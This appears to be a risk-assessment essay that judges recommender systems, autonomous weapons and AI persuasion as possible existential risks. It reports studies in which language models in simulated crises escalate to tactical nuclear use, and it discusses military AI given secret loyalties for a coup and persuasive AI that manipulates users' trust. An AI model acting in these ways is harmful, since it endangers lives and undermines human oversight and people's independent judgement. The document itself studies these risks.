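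The first two verdicts can both apply to the same technology. So can the second and the last, when a harm is bad enough to justify action today regardless of its effect on the long-term future. When more than one verdict applies, the assessor should give a verdict for each route. If there is no evidence either way about a crucial link, it is better to report a provisional verdict with the range of estimates behind it than to treat the missing evidence as proof of safety.

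## Judging recommender systems

Recommender systems order the feeds that billions of people read, and researchers have run experiments on those feeds with thousands of volunteers. The early steps in the argument that feeds could lead to catastrophe therefore have better evidence than most claims about existential risk.

### How a feed chooses what to show

X (formerly Twitter) describes its "For You" feed in notes to the code it released in May 2026. The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and adds others from across the platform. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in particular ways, such as liking it or replying. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

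score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(repost) + w₃ × Pr(reply) + …

The weights can favor hostile posts without anyone intending it. In the formula that Twitter published in March 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A user might have a 10% chance of liking a friendly post, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. If a retweet is worth 1, that post scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135, or about 0.2. An insulting post with chances of 4%, 1% and 3% scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84, so it ranks far higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it.

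The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the formula also gave a high weight to the chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". This was only a partial remedy, because someone busy arguing with a post may never click that.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that most settings in the newer code have neutral or inactive default values, so a reader can see which mechanisms exist but not how strongly each one acts. Researchers therefore have to look at what the feed shows. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews several such audits, including one by Milli and colleagues, who found that the feed amplifies divisive posts that users say they do not want. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that left-leaning users got 80%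 more toxic content in the For You feed than in the chronological one, while right-leaning users got about the same amount in both.

A feed could also change what people want. Someone who keeps seeing angry political posts may come to expect them and follow the accounts that write them, and the system then learns from the new behaviour. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) argues that recommender systems shape preferences as well as reflecting them, though the argument is philosophical and includes no new measurements. A stronger version of the worry concerns systems trained to maximise a person's activity over months. This training could favour recommendations that make users easier to please or predict, even if nobody at the company wanted to change users.

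### The case for making feeds a priority

The best-known argument within effective altruism is Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019). They criticize feeds for optimizing for clicks and time spent, which are only loosely related to what users care about. They call a recommender "aligned" if it serves what people would choose with more information and more time to think. They assess the cause by its scale, neglectedness and solvability, the criteria 80,000 Hours uses.

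They used a rough figure of 2.4 billion hours a day for the time people spend on these services, which comes to 100 million person-years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, people would gain a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) annually, where one QALY is a year in full health. They thought that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full-time on the problem, and that another 100 might solve much of it within a few years.

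Vendrov and Nixon put more weight on spillover to the alignment of AGI. Recommender systems have to learn what people value from plentiful but messy feedback and withstand manipulation by marketers and intelligence agencies. Vendrov and Nixon expected solutions to these problems to carry over to more advanced AI. They guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem, and that the work would cut AI risk by 0.01–0.1%. They used 80,000 Hours' figure of 3 billion QALYs a year for the scale of AI risk. Multiplying that figure by the reduction in risk gives a spillover benefit of 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about as large as the direct benefit.

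Their final scores ran from 20 to 26, on a scale where 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and AI risk 27. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything, and the two of them estimated a 30% chance that their whole model of the problem was badly wrong.

A grantmaker could accept all of this without calling recommender systems an existential risk. The direct benefit is better daily lives for people alive today, and the spillover argument is that work on feeds is practice for a different danger. The spillover argument is also weaker now that AI companies train chatbots directly on people's judgements of their answers, because researchers no longer need a social media feed to collect human feedback on a large scale.

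Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that he was "pretty unconvinced that there even is a major problem", though he was not convinced of the opposite either. Of the four sources on harm that Vendrov and Nixon had linked to, two were news articles, one was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones and reduced mental capacity. Shah thought email might be just as much to blame for the reduced capacity.

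Shah also argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a change to such a large system will help or hurt. One proposal would let users tell the feed in plain language what they wanted. Shah imagined people using this to find endless proof that their opponents were terrible, which would leave them more polarised. As for spillover, he advised anyone whose real concern was AGI to work on AGI.

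In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their post accepting that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but they still thought their main argument stood. A Netflix engineer in the same discussion said they did not know how anyone would measure a recommender's alignment with its users. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not hours viewed, so its interests may already be fairly close to those of its customers.

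### Feeds as an existential risk

The stronger claim reached a wide audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary from September 2020. Grimes (2020) raised the film's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, suggesting that the algorithms might threaten humanity's potential rather than its survival. Pablo Stafforini had not seen the film but doubted the claim. He thought many of the listed effects were terrible but could not see how they amounted to an existential catastrophe, unless the idea was that surveillance by technology companies could lead to a permanent dystopia. Stefan Schubert linked to research suggesting that fake news and "echo chambers" were smaller problems than people assumed.

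Lê Nguyên Hoang, who had written elsewhere that aligning present-day algorithms should be a priority, gave the thread's fullest defence. People who fear AGI usually believe that a powerful optimiser can be dangerous whatever its purpose. Hoang pointed out that companies had spent far more money and computing power on recommender systems than on GPT-3, then a leading language model, and concluded that the same people should fear recommender systems. But AGI is frightening because of its general ability, and a system can be very good at one task while being able to do little else. The comparison with GPT-3 is also out of date, since the most capable systems are now general models.

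His argument about attention is better. If a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 broke out while everyone was absorbed in political scandals, governments and the public would respond less well. Feeds direct the attention of billions of people, including the scientists and officials who would have to act. *Donating against short term AI risks*, another Forum post, passes on a similar worry about a second contributing route, in which feeds help populist parties that then oppose climate measures and international cooperation.

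James Banks described a route that would need no separate disaster, in which algorithms might gradually change people's preferences until they freely chose lives that earlier generations would have found empty. He imagined people living pleasant but shallow lives in virtual reality, or accepting recommended changes to their genes that made them easier to satisfy and control. He was not sure whether this would technically be an existential risk. It would be one on an expected-value definition if most of the future's value disappeared and people no longer wanted it back. But a feed that orders posts cannot do this by itself, and the change would have to continue in the same direction for many generations.

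Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who appears in the documentary, called the problem "the climate change of culture" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and K. Harris, 2020). Scientists studied dying coral, melting glaciers and acid oceans separately until they had a theory that connected them. Tristan Harris thinks that shorter attention spans, loneliness, polarisation and distrust also share one cause, a business model built on selling attention. The loss of a shared reality worries him most. He also claimed that the machines profit by making people more predictable.

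Wiblin sympathised with the film's conclusions but did not find its arguments fully convincing. Climate scientists could measure the common cause and calculate its effects. Harris preferred to look at broad trends rather than argue over particular measurements, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against his claims. According to The Great Simplification's *Ep 214*, his organisation has since turned from social media to AI, after people inside AI laboratories warned him in early 2023 of risks orders of magnitude larger.

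### What happens when researchers change the feed

Most experiments measure affective polarisation, meaning how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Volunteers rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The first large tests took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta to alter Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues gave people a chronological feed for three months, in a study of more than 20,000 users on each platform. Related experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or made posts from like-minded sources less prominent. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

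Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) focused on hostile posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 American users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024, without needing the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model picked out political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

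People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts attracted more than non-political posts. A feed may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts.

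In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) exposed a weakness in the experiments on Meta's platforms by testing the effects of switching X's algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks.

Switching the recommender system off changed none of the measured political attitudes. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

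Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. The algorithm showed people conservative activists, some people followed those accounts, and the accounts stayed in their feeds afterwards. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss influence that the algorithm has already had. The difference could also arise because people who choose the chronological feed react differently from those who don't. Only about 1,200 of the participants had been using that feed to begin with.

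Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments. Their extension changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. One group kept the normal feeds, and each of the others got one of five alternatives. Some ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or reasoning, one added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum, and others selected posts that challenged stereotypes or would interest both parties.

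Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. The alternatives had no detectable effect on empathy, well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily drive users away. But participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

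### What a few thousand volunteers cannot reveal

An experiment of this kind compares people who live in the same society. If feeds have made politicians ruder or newspapers more sensational, both groups live with the result, so comparing them does not reveal it. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate these wider effects. They expect that changing the feed for everyone would do more, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and because writers and politicians would adapt to what the feed promotes. They also could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These are good reasons to think 1.5 points is an underestimate, but they don't show by how much.

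Averages also hide rare cases. If a feed pushed one user in 100,000 towards political violence, a study of 9,386 people would probably include none of them, while a platform with three billion users would have 30,000. The same problem affects research on mental health, where a study can find no effect on average well-being even if a feed seriously harms a vulnerable minority. Machidon cites an Amnesty International investigation which found that TikTok steered users interested in mental health towards distressing videos.

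Another limitation is that six months, though long enough for users to adjust to a new feed, is too short to show how growing up with one affects a generation. Multiplying the measured effect by the number of years could give the wrong answer, because attitudes may settle at a new level after a few months. All these experiments also took place in the United States, and the same posts might do more damage in a country with weaker institutions or recent ethnic violence.

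### Could the damage be permanent, and where might it lead?

None of the measured harms looks permanent. The emotional effects faded within days, and researchers could make feelings towards the other party warmer or colder by reordering posts. People's choices of which accounts to follow in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment are more durable, but anyone can unfollow an account. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Companies often change their algorithms, and European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from theirs. A feed would do lasting damage if it weakened people's wish or ability to correct it, but no experiment has found this effect.

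The contributing route through political division has five links, and the evidence thins out along the way.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feeds show some users more hostile or divisive posts | Audits of X support this, though results vary with the user's politics |
| Such posts make people dislike their opponents more | Experiments on X found small effects |
| Dislike leads people to accept violence or undemocratic rule | Researchers disagree, and Stray and colleagues found no change in support for violence |
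| A divided country mishandles a pandemic, a war scare or a new technology | Plausible, but no feed experiment tests it |
| The disaster that follows is existential | Depends mainly on the disaster |

A small effect could still matter if it touched the largest risks. The minimum for a significant risk factor was 0.1 percentage points of existential risk over the century. Take Ord's estimate of one in six for the total, and assume that half of it depends on how well governments and the public respond. Feeds would then have to make that half about 1.2% larger, since

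0.001 ÷ (1/12) = 0.012.

Whether they do so depends on how dangerous polarisation is, which nobody has measured. Stray and colleagues report that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, or 24 points in all. The alternative feeds removed 1.5 points, a sixteenth of that rise. If the whole rise made the politically sensitive half of existential risk 5% larger, feeds would add about 0.03 percentage points of existential risk, a quarter of the minimum. To reach the minimum, feeds would have to account for about six points of the rise, nearly four times the measured effect.

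Feeds can hardly be responsible for much more than 12 of the 24 points, because Facebook did not exist for about the first half of those four decades. If they caused all 12, they would add about 0.2 percentage points, twice the minimum. The 5% is invented, and the calculation applies an American measure to the whole world. It also ignores other routes to harm, such as the effect on attention that worries Hoang, and the good that feeds do when they spread a useful warning quickly. Still, it shows that the answer could be above or below the minimum.

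### The verdict on recommender systems

On present evidence, recommender systems are not a direct existential risk. The only direct route anyone has described, in which algorithms permanently reshape human preferences, has no evidence for its decisive steps and relies on technologies other than feeds. As contributors to existential risk, recommender systems are provisionally best judged to fall below the minimum for a significant risk factor, though the plausible range extends above it. They would exceed the minimum only if they affected society much more than they affect individuals, or if polarisation were strongly linked to catastrophe, and so far there is no good evidence for either.

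The harm from recommender systems is still serious and can be judged on its own scale. A funder can support an audit of video recommendations because it would protect teenagers or improve the news people see, and can compare it with other ways to achieve those goals. The case for a modest grant to study effects on whole societies is different, because estimates of those effects vary widely and better data could narrow the range.

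Several findings would change the verdict. One would be a shift of six points or more in polarisation across whole countries or regions after a platform changed its ranking. Another would be evidence from a real emergency that feeds had made a government's response much worse; showing that false posts had circulated would not be enough. Assessors would also have reason to reconsider the direct route if researchers found that systems trained for long-term engagement altered people's values and left them less willing to change back. If one government or company gained control of most of the world's feeds and used them to stay in power, the danger would be much greater, but an assessor should classify it under concentration of power and judge the feed as one of its tools.

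## Judging autonomous weapons

Researchers can't run controlled trials of great-power wars, so there is less evidence on autonomous weapons than on social media feeds. But the catastrophes people fear from these weapons are easier to picture: mass killing, nuclear war, and a tyranny whose army will never turn against it. Different kinds of autonomous weapons add different amounts to the risk of each, and public debate often fails to distinguish between them.

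### Four kinds of military AI

Defensive systems shoot down incoming missiles, shells or drones, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. Anti-personnel swarms would consist of many small, cheap drones that look for people and attack them. Large autonomous platforms are uncrewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles. They mainly target other military equipment, but they could eventually do much of the work of crews and soldiers.

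AI used for warning, advice and command doesn't fire weapons. It might be used to judge whether a radar signal is a missile, suggest how a general should respond to an attack, or help pass orders to nuclear forces. As long as a person decides whether to shoot, it isn't an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. Assessors still need to consider it because it could influence a decision to start a nuclear war.

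### Aguirre's case and Bogosian's

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre (2020), co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives the institute's three reasons for concern. First, some autonomous anti-personnel weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army. Second, autonomous weapons of all kinds could make wars more likely to start and to spread. Third, an agreement to restrict them would be practice for governing AGI, which will also require rival powers to cooperate. Aguirre wants a treaty that bans the most dangerous classes and regulates others. His argument doesn't cover AI used for strategy and advice.

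Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, had already argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that opposing autonomous weapons was a poor use of effort. He doubted that killing by machine was morally worse than killing by people. In an artillery strike, one soldier requests fire, others check the coordinates and a gun crew shoots, and nobody deliberates about each death. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thought it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

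Bogosian also questioned the common fear that governments will go to war more often once machines replace soldiers. He assumed that half of the people killed in wars are civilians. If robots replaced every soldier and nothing else changed, each war would kill half as many people, so wars would have to become more than twice as common for total deaths to rise. He calculated that this would happen only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of the total losses from war. He thought total deaths could either rise or fall. Remotely controlled vehicles would also keep soldiers out of danger, so banning only autonomous weapons would not remove the incentive to go to war more often.

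This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that robots will make war deadlier. But it concerns the average war, and whether autonomous weapons pose an existential risk depends on rare wars.

### Could the weapons themselves kill almost everyone?

Aguirre argued that swarms of autonomous weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear strike on a city, for far less than it costs to develop nuclear weapons. They would be easier to hide and could single out an ethnic group. They would also leave buildings standing, so an attacker could take over the territory immediately. He thought these features made governments more likely to use them.

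A commenter on his post, apparently Bogosian, replied that people could shelter, that defences would improve along with the drones, and that no terrorist group could manufacture weapons on such a scale. The commenter added that nobody seemed to be developing the killer drones shown in a Future of Life Institute film three years earlier. Aguirre answered that the film was a warning about the future, and that a Turkish company was already making worrying drones. He agreed that small states that buy or build the weapons are a far greater danger than terrorists acting alone.

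A similar argument followed Bogosian's own post. He thought people should be slow to believe that a new weapon will favour attackers, since defenders can use new technology too. Another commenter pointed out that guns, explosives and nuclear weapons had all increased the number of civilians a group of a given size could kill.

Even if Aguirre is right about cost, it would be hard to cause human extinction with drones. At the costs he assumed, killing eight billion people would take about $3 trillion, roughly what the world spends on its armed forces in a year. The attacker would also have to reach every remote village and island, and keep attacking while governments fought back. Drones have to come from factories and they run out of power, whereas a pathogen spreads from person to person without further effort by whoever released it.

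Survivors could also rebuild much faster than after a nuclear war if swarms left farms, power stations and libraries intact. The exceptions are machines that copy themselves, or an AI system that hunts people for years with no human in charge. In either case the main danger would be losing control of a very capable AI, so assessors should classify it as a loss-of-control risk.

Matthijs Maas and colleagues reached a similar view in their chapter on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophic risk. They judged that cost and limits on production make swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, and they worried more about AI's effect on nuclear weapons. Over a longer period, a major power that invested heavily in swarms could make killing on a global scale possible. That would be a global catastrophic risk, but there is no good argument that it would end humanity.

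### Escalation to a great-power or nuclear war

Aguirre worries most about machines that fight other machines. Commanders want to know what their weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict a weapon can trap it. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons faster and less predictable. When two such forces meet, neither government may be able to foresee the result or step in before the fighting spreads. A country that built in a pause for human judgement would be at a disadvantage.

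Bogosian accepted that machines could speed up an outbreak of violence, but he expected the aftermath to be calmer, since a government can accept compensation for a wrecked machine more easily than for dead soldiers. An incident in June 2019 gives this some support. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Trump had time to reconsider, and Aguirre expects leaders to lose that time.

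Aguirre put numbers on the danger. He thought a large nuclear war would probably kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and he cited estimates of its probability over the next few decades that ran from about 0.5% to 20%. If autonomous weapons made such a war a tenth more likely, the expected loss at the low end would be

0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion = 500,000 lives,

and at the high end about 140 million.

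The sceptical commenter compared this with the 87,000 people a year then dying in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. The commenter thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic, but agreed that it would outweigh the lives saved. The commenter later accepted that nuclear escalation was much more important than some of the direct effects.

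At the low end of Aguirre's ranges, autonomous weapons would have to make nuclear war 13% more likely to cancel out the reduction in casualties. If a nuclear war would kill four billion people and has a 10% chance of happening, making it 0.16% more likely would be enough. Nobody could detect an effect that small, so the casualty argument for the weapons depends on the assumption that they have almost no effect on nuclear risk.

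Expected deaths don't measure existential risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century at about one in 1,000, because even a terrible war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If autonomous weapons raised existential risk only through nuclear war, they would have to double that chance to add 0.1 percentage points, the minimum for a significant risk factor.

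Ord's guess for great-power war as a whole, including its indirect effects, was much higher, at one in 60. To reach the minimum, military AI would have to account for

0.001 ÷ (1/60) = 0.06,

or 6% of that contribution. This is a modest share for a technology that could change how quickly leaders have to act in a crisis, though nobody has measured it.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, takes this wider view and, unlike Aguirre, includes early warning and decision support. It calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power conflict, nuclear war and accidents with AGI. It warns of pressure to decide faster, accidents in complicated systems, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement).

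A Soviet false alarm shows why automation bias matters. In September 1983, a satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. He distrusted the system because he knew it was new. An officer whose AI had been right for years might find a false alarm much harder to dismiss.

### Language models in simulated crises

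Researchers can at least test how AI advisers behave in imaginary crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put its nuclear forces on alert. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of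 these cases the program had simulated an accident by replacing GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The two kinds of game used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. All the games also had winners and losers, and no real people died in a nuclear strike, so a model's choices in them may be a poor guide to how it would advise a real government.

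Models showed far more restraint when tested with a second method. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crises written by international relations experts and offered five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, though the models threatened it in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the set-up probably explains much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues counted answers to single questions, while Payne counted whole games in which a crisis could escalate over many turns.

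The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, which might reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? (2026)* found that, in a game where only one country had nuclear weapons, some models launched them far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

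Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and the models could not ask for more information or consult an ally. Payne cites one study that did include a human comparison, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

These studies give governments a good reason to keep language models away from nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but those promises don't prevent a leader from reading an AI's advice. Nobody has shown how much such advice would change what leaders do. The studies don't show how autonomous weapons would behave, because none of them tested a weapon.

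### An arms race that weakens AI safety

Governments racing to build military AI might take less care with much more powerful systems. Ord put existential risk from AI this century at 10%. An arms race that raised it only to 10.1% would add 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to reach the minimum.

Bogosian doubted that autonomous weapons would make much difference to the race. When he wrote, militaries were behind universities and technology companies in AI research, and commercial competition gave everyone a reason to hurry. Companies still build the leading models. He also thought that military work could improve safety, since autonomous weapons would be among the most strictly tested machines.

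One of Bogosian's readers worried that states would share less information about AI as it became more important to their armed forces. Bogosian answered that navies keep warship designs secret without making cruise liners less safe. The comparison is weak, because the same general AI model can serve civilian and military customers, and secrecy about its military uses could hide faults that affect everyone.

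Aguirre saw autonomous weapons as a chance to practise coordinating on AGI. Bodies that work on AI governance usually leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they gain no experience with the conflicts that would matter most in a race to AGI. The sceptical commenter asked what the treaty against landmines had taught about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison, and that an agreement would teach little unless it covered something militaries cared about. He agreed with another commenter that countries can fail to cooperate even when they all know they would be better off doing so.

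The rehearsal argument is about the benefits of a treaty, as Vendrov and Nixon's spillover argument was about the benefits of work on feeds. As a source of risk, autonomous weapons are probably a small part of a rivalry that would exist without them. Competition between governments over military AI as a whole could well reach the minimum, though no study has measured how that competition affects safety.

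### Armies that cannot refuse

Rulers depend on soldiers, who sometimes disobey orders that an automated force might obey. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Aguirre described the resulting dilemma for designers, who risk losing human control of a weapon if it can reject its commander's orders, but remove a barrier to atrocities if it can't. He was unsure whether autonomous weapons would make states more or less stable. A commenter replied that if the weapons allowed autocrats to survive without popular support, this might be one of their most troubling effects.

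Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups describes three ways a few people could gain this power. A head of state could openly order military AI that is loyal to one person. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. Because of the second possibility, even a democracy with careful laws could be at risk if it can't check what its software will do.

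A regime could not hold power with small attack drones alone, because it also has to guard buildings, control streets, manage supplies and collect taxes. The danger therefore grows as machines replace soldiers, police and officials. No country has automated its armed forces to anything like this extent.

A coup in one country becomes an existential catastrophe only if the new regime goes on to dominate the rest of the world, perhaps because it also leads in AI, and then makes its rule permanent. MacAskill and Assadi's account of an AGI that enforces a constitution offers a mechanism for permanence. The step from one country to the whole world has the least support, since other nuclear powers would resist. As an invented example, give an AI-enabled coup in a leading power a 10% chance this century, world domination after it a 10% chance, and permanence after that another 10%. The product is

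0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points.

The route from autonomous weapons to existential catastrophe is direct, and there is an argument for each step, although the argument for world domination is weak. Governments could require several people to authorise any use of force at home, have outsiders test military AI for hidden loyalties, and program it to refuse unlawful orders. These precautions would be hard to enforce because whoever controls the software could remove some of them, so human soldiers might remain the best safeguard for a long time.

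### Use in war and the treaty talks

Autonomous weapons have probably been used in battle, but in small numbers. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists believe that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few instances, but that armies have not yet adopted them widely. Aguirre had already mentioned drones of concern in the wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. Individual attacks are hard to confirm as autonomous because video and wreckage rarely show whether a person chose the target. These cases are evidence that the technology exists, but they don't show whether it makes wars spread.

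Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that an expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But decisions require consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

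States ended up arguing over individual words. "Negotiate" became "elaborate" in the early hours of the last day, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

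The result weakens Aguirre's hope that these weapons would be an easy first success for cooperation between military powers. It is more favorable to the approach of Founders Pledge, which advises donors to fund confidence-building measures (steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises) and research on strategic risks. Founders Pledge would begin with the countries most likely to use the weapons, perhaps in talks between two governments. Aguirre expected anything less than an international agreement to have little effect on many of the dangers. For now, though, a funder worried about nuclear escalation has more reason to support the smaller steps, which can also cover warning systems and AI advice.

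### A verdict for each class and route

All the verdicts below are provisional. "Below minimum" means below the minimum for a significant risk factor.

| Class | Mass killing | Escalation | Weaker AI safety | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive systems | No credible route | Below minimum, except missile defences that threaten nuclear deterrence | Below minimum | No credible route |
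| Anti-personnel swarms | Global catastrophic risk if a major power builds them on a huge scale | Below minimum alone | Below minimum alone | Contributing tool |
| Large autonomous platforms | Serious harm in war | Significant risk factor together with AI for warning and command | Below minimum alone | Direct existential risk if they replace most soldiers |
| AI for warning, advice and command | Only through other weapons | Significant risk factor | Could be significant as part of a wider military AI race | Direct existential risk if combined with automated forces |

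Missile defences are an exception because nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate. A defence that stopped nearly all incoming missiles could tempt its owner to strike first, or frighten a rival into doing so.

The verdicts on escalation depend on the judgement that military AI could account for at least 6% of the danger from great-power war. Someone who thinks leaders will still have enough time to intervene, or will react more calmly to losing machines than to losing soldiers, could reasonably put both classes below the minimum. Records of real clashes between uncrewed forces would help settle this, especially if they showed whether commanders managed to stop the fighting.

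The verdict on seizure of power applies to armed forces that don't exist yet. A grantmaker should compare work on this route to seizing power with other projects against extreme power concentration. A regulator should track the share of soldiers and police that machines have replaced, since the number of armed drones is a poor measure of the danger. Swarms may deserve a ban much sooner, because they could make massacres easier.

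## Judging AI persuasion

People who call AI persuasion an existential risk can mean different things. Some mean mass influence, in which chatbots change the opinions of large numbers of people, for example before an election. Others mean epistemic damage, in which a society gets worse at finding out what is true and acting on it. Still others mean capture, in which an AI system or its owner uses persuasion to take power or to make an ideology permanent. Researchers have good experimental evidence of mass influence, at least in the short term. The most plausible routes to an existential catastrophe involve capture, which is much harder to test. Anyone who treats these three claims as one may use the evidence for mass influence to support a conclusion about capture.

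### The argument before the experiments

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, set out the case for treating AI persuasion as an existential risk in a post on LessWrong. The tools he considered included feeds that select what people read, chatbots that argue for a cause, and software that coaches someone through a conversation. He expected them to become powerful before AGI, because persuasion doesn't require fully general ability and software can learn from millions of conversations.

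Kokotajlo thought ideologies would use these tools on their own members as well as outsiders. The richest movements would have the most data and the best tools, so there might eventually be fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies. People would then find it harder to notice and solve shared problems, including the dangers of AI, and wars would become more likely. He called this decline an existential risk factor, though he expected it to be gradual and defences to improve too. He gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better description.

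Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, was more specific about the technology. She described three systems and estimated the chance that developers could build each one at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

- **A highly persuasive avatar (15%).** People know that it may be lying, but after talking to it, half of them trust it above other sources for the next few days.
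- **A companion (30%).** After some months, half of its users have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would.
- **An assistant (30%).** It is so reliable on everyday matters that half of its users also trust it on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news.

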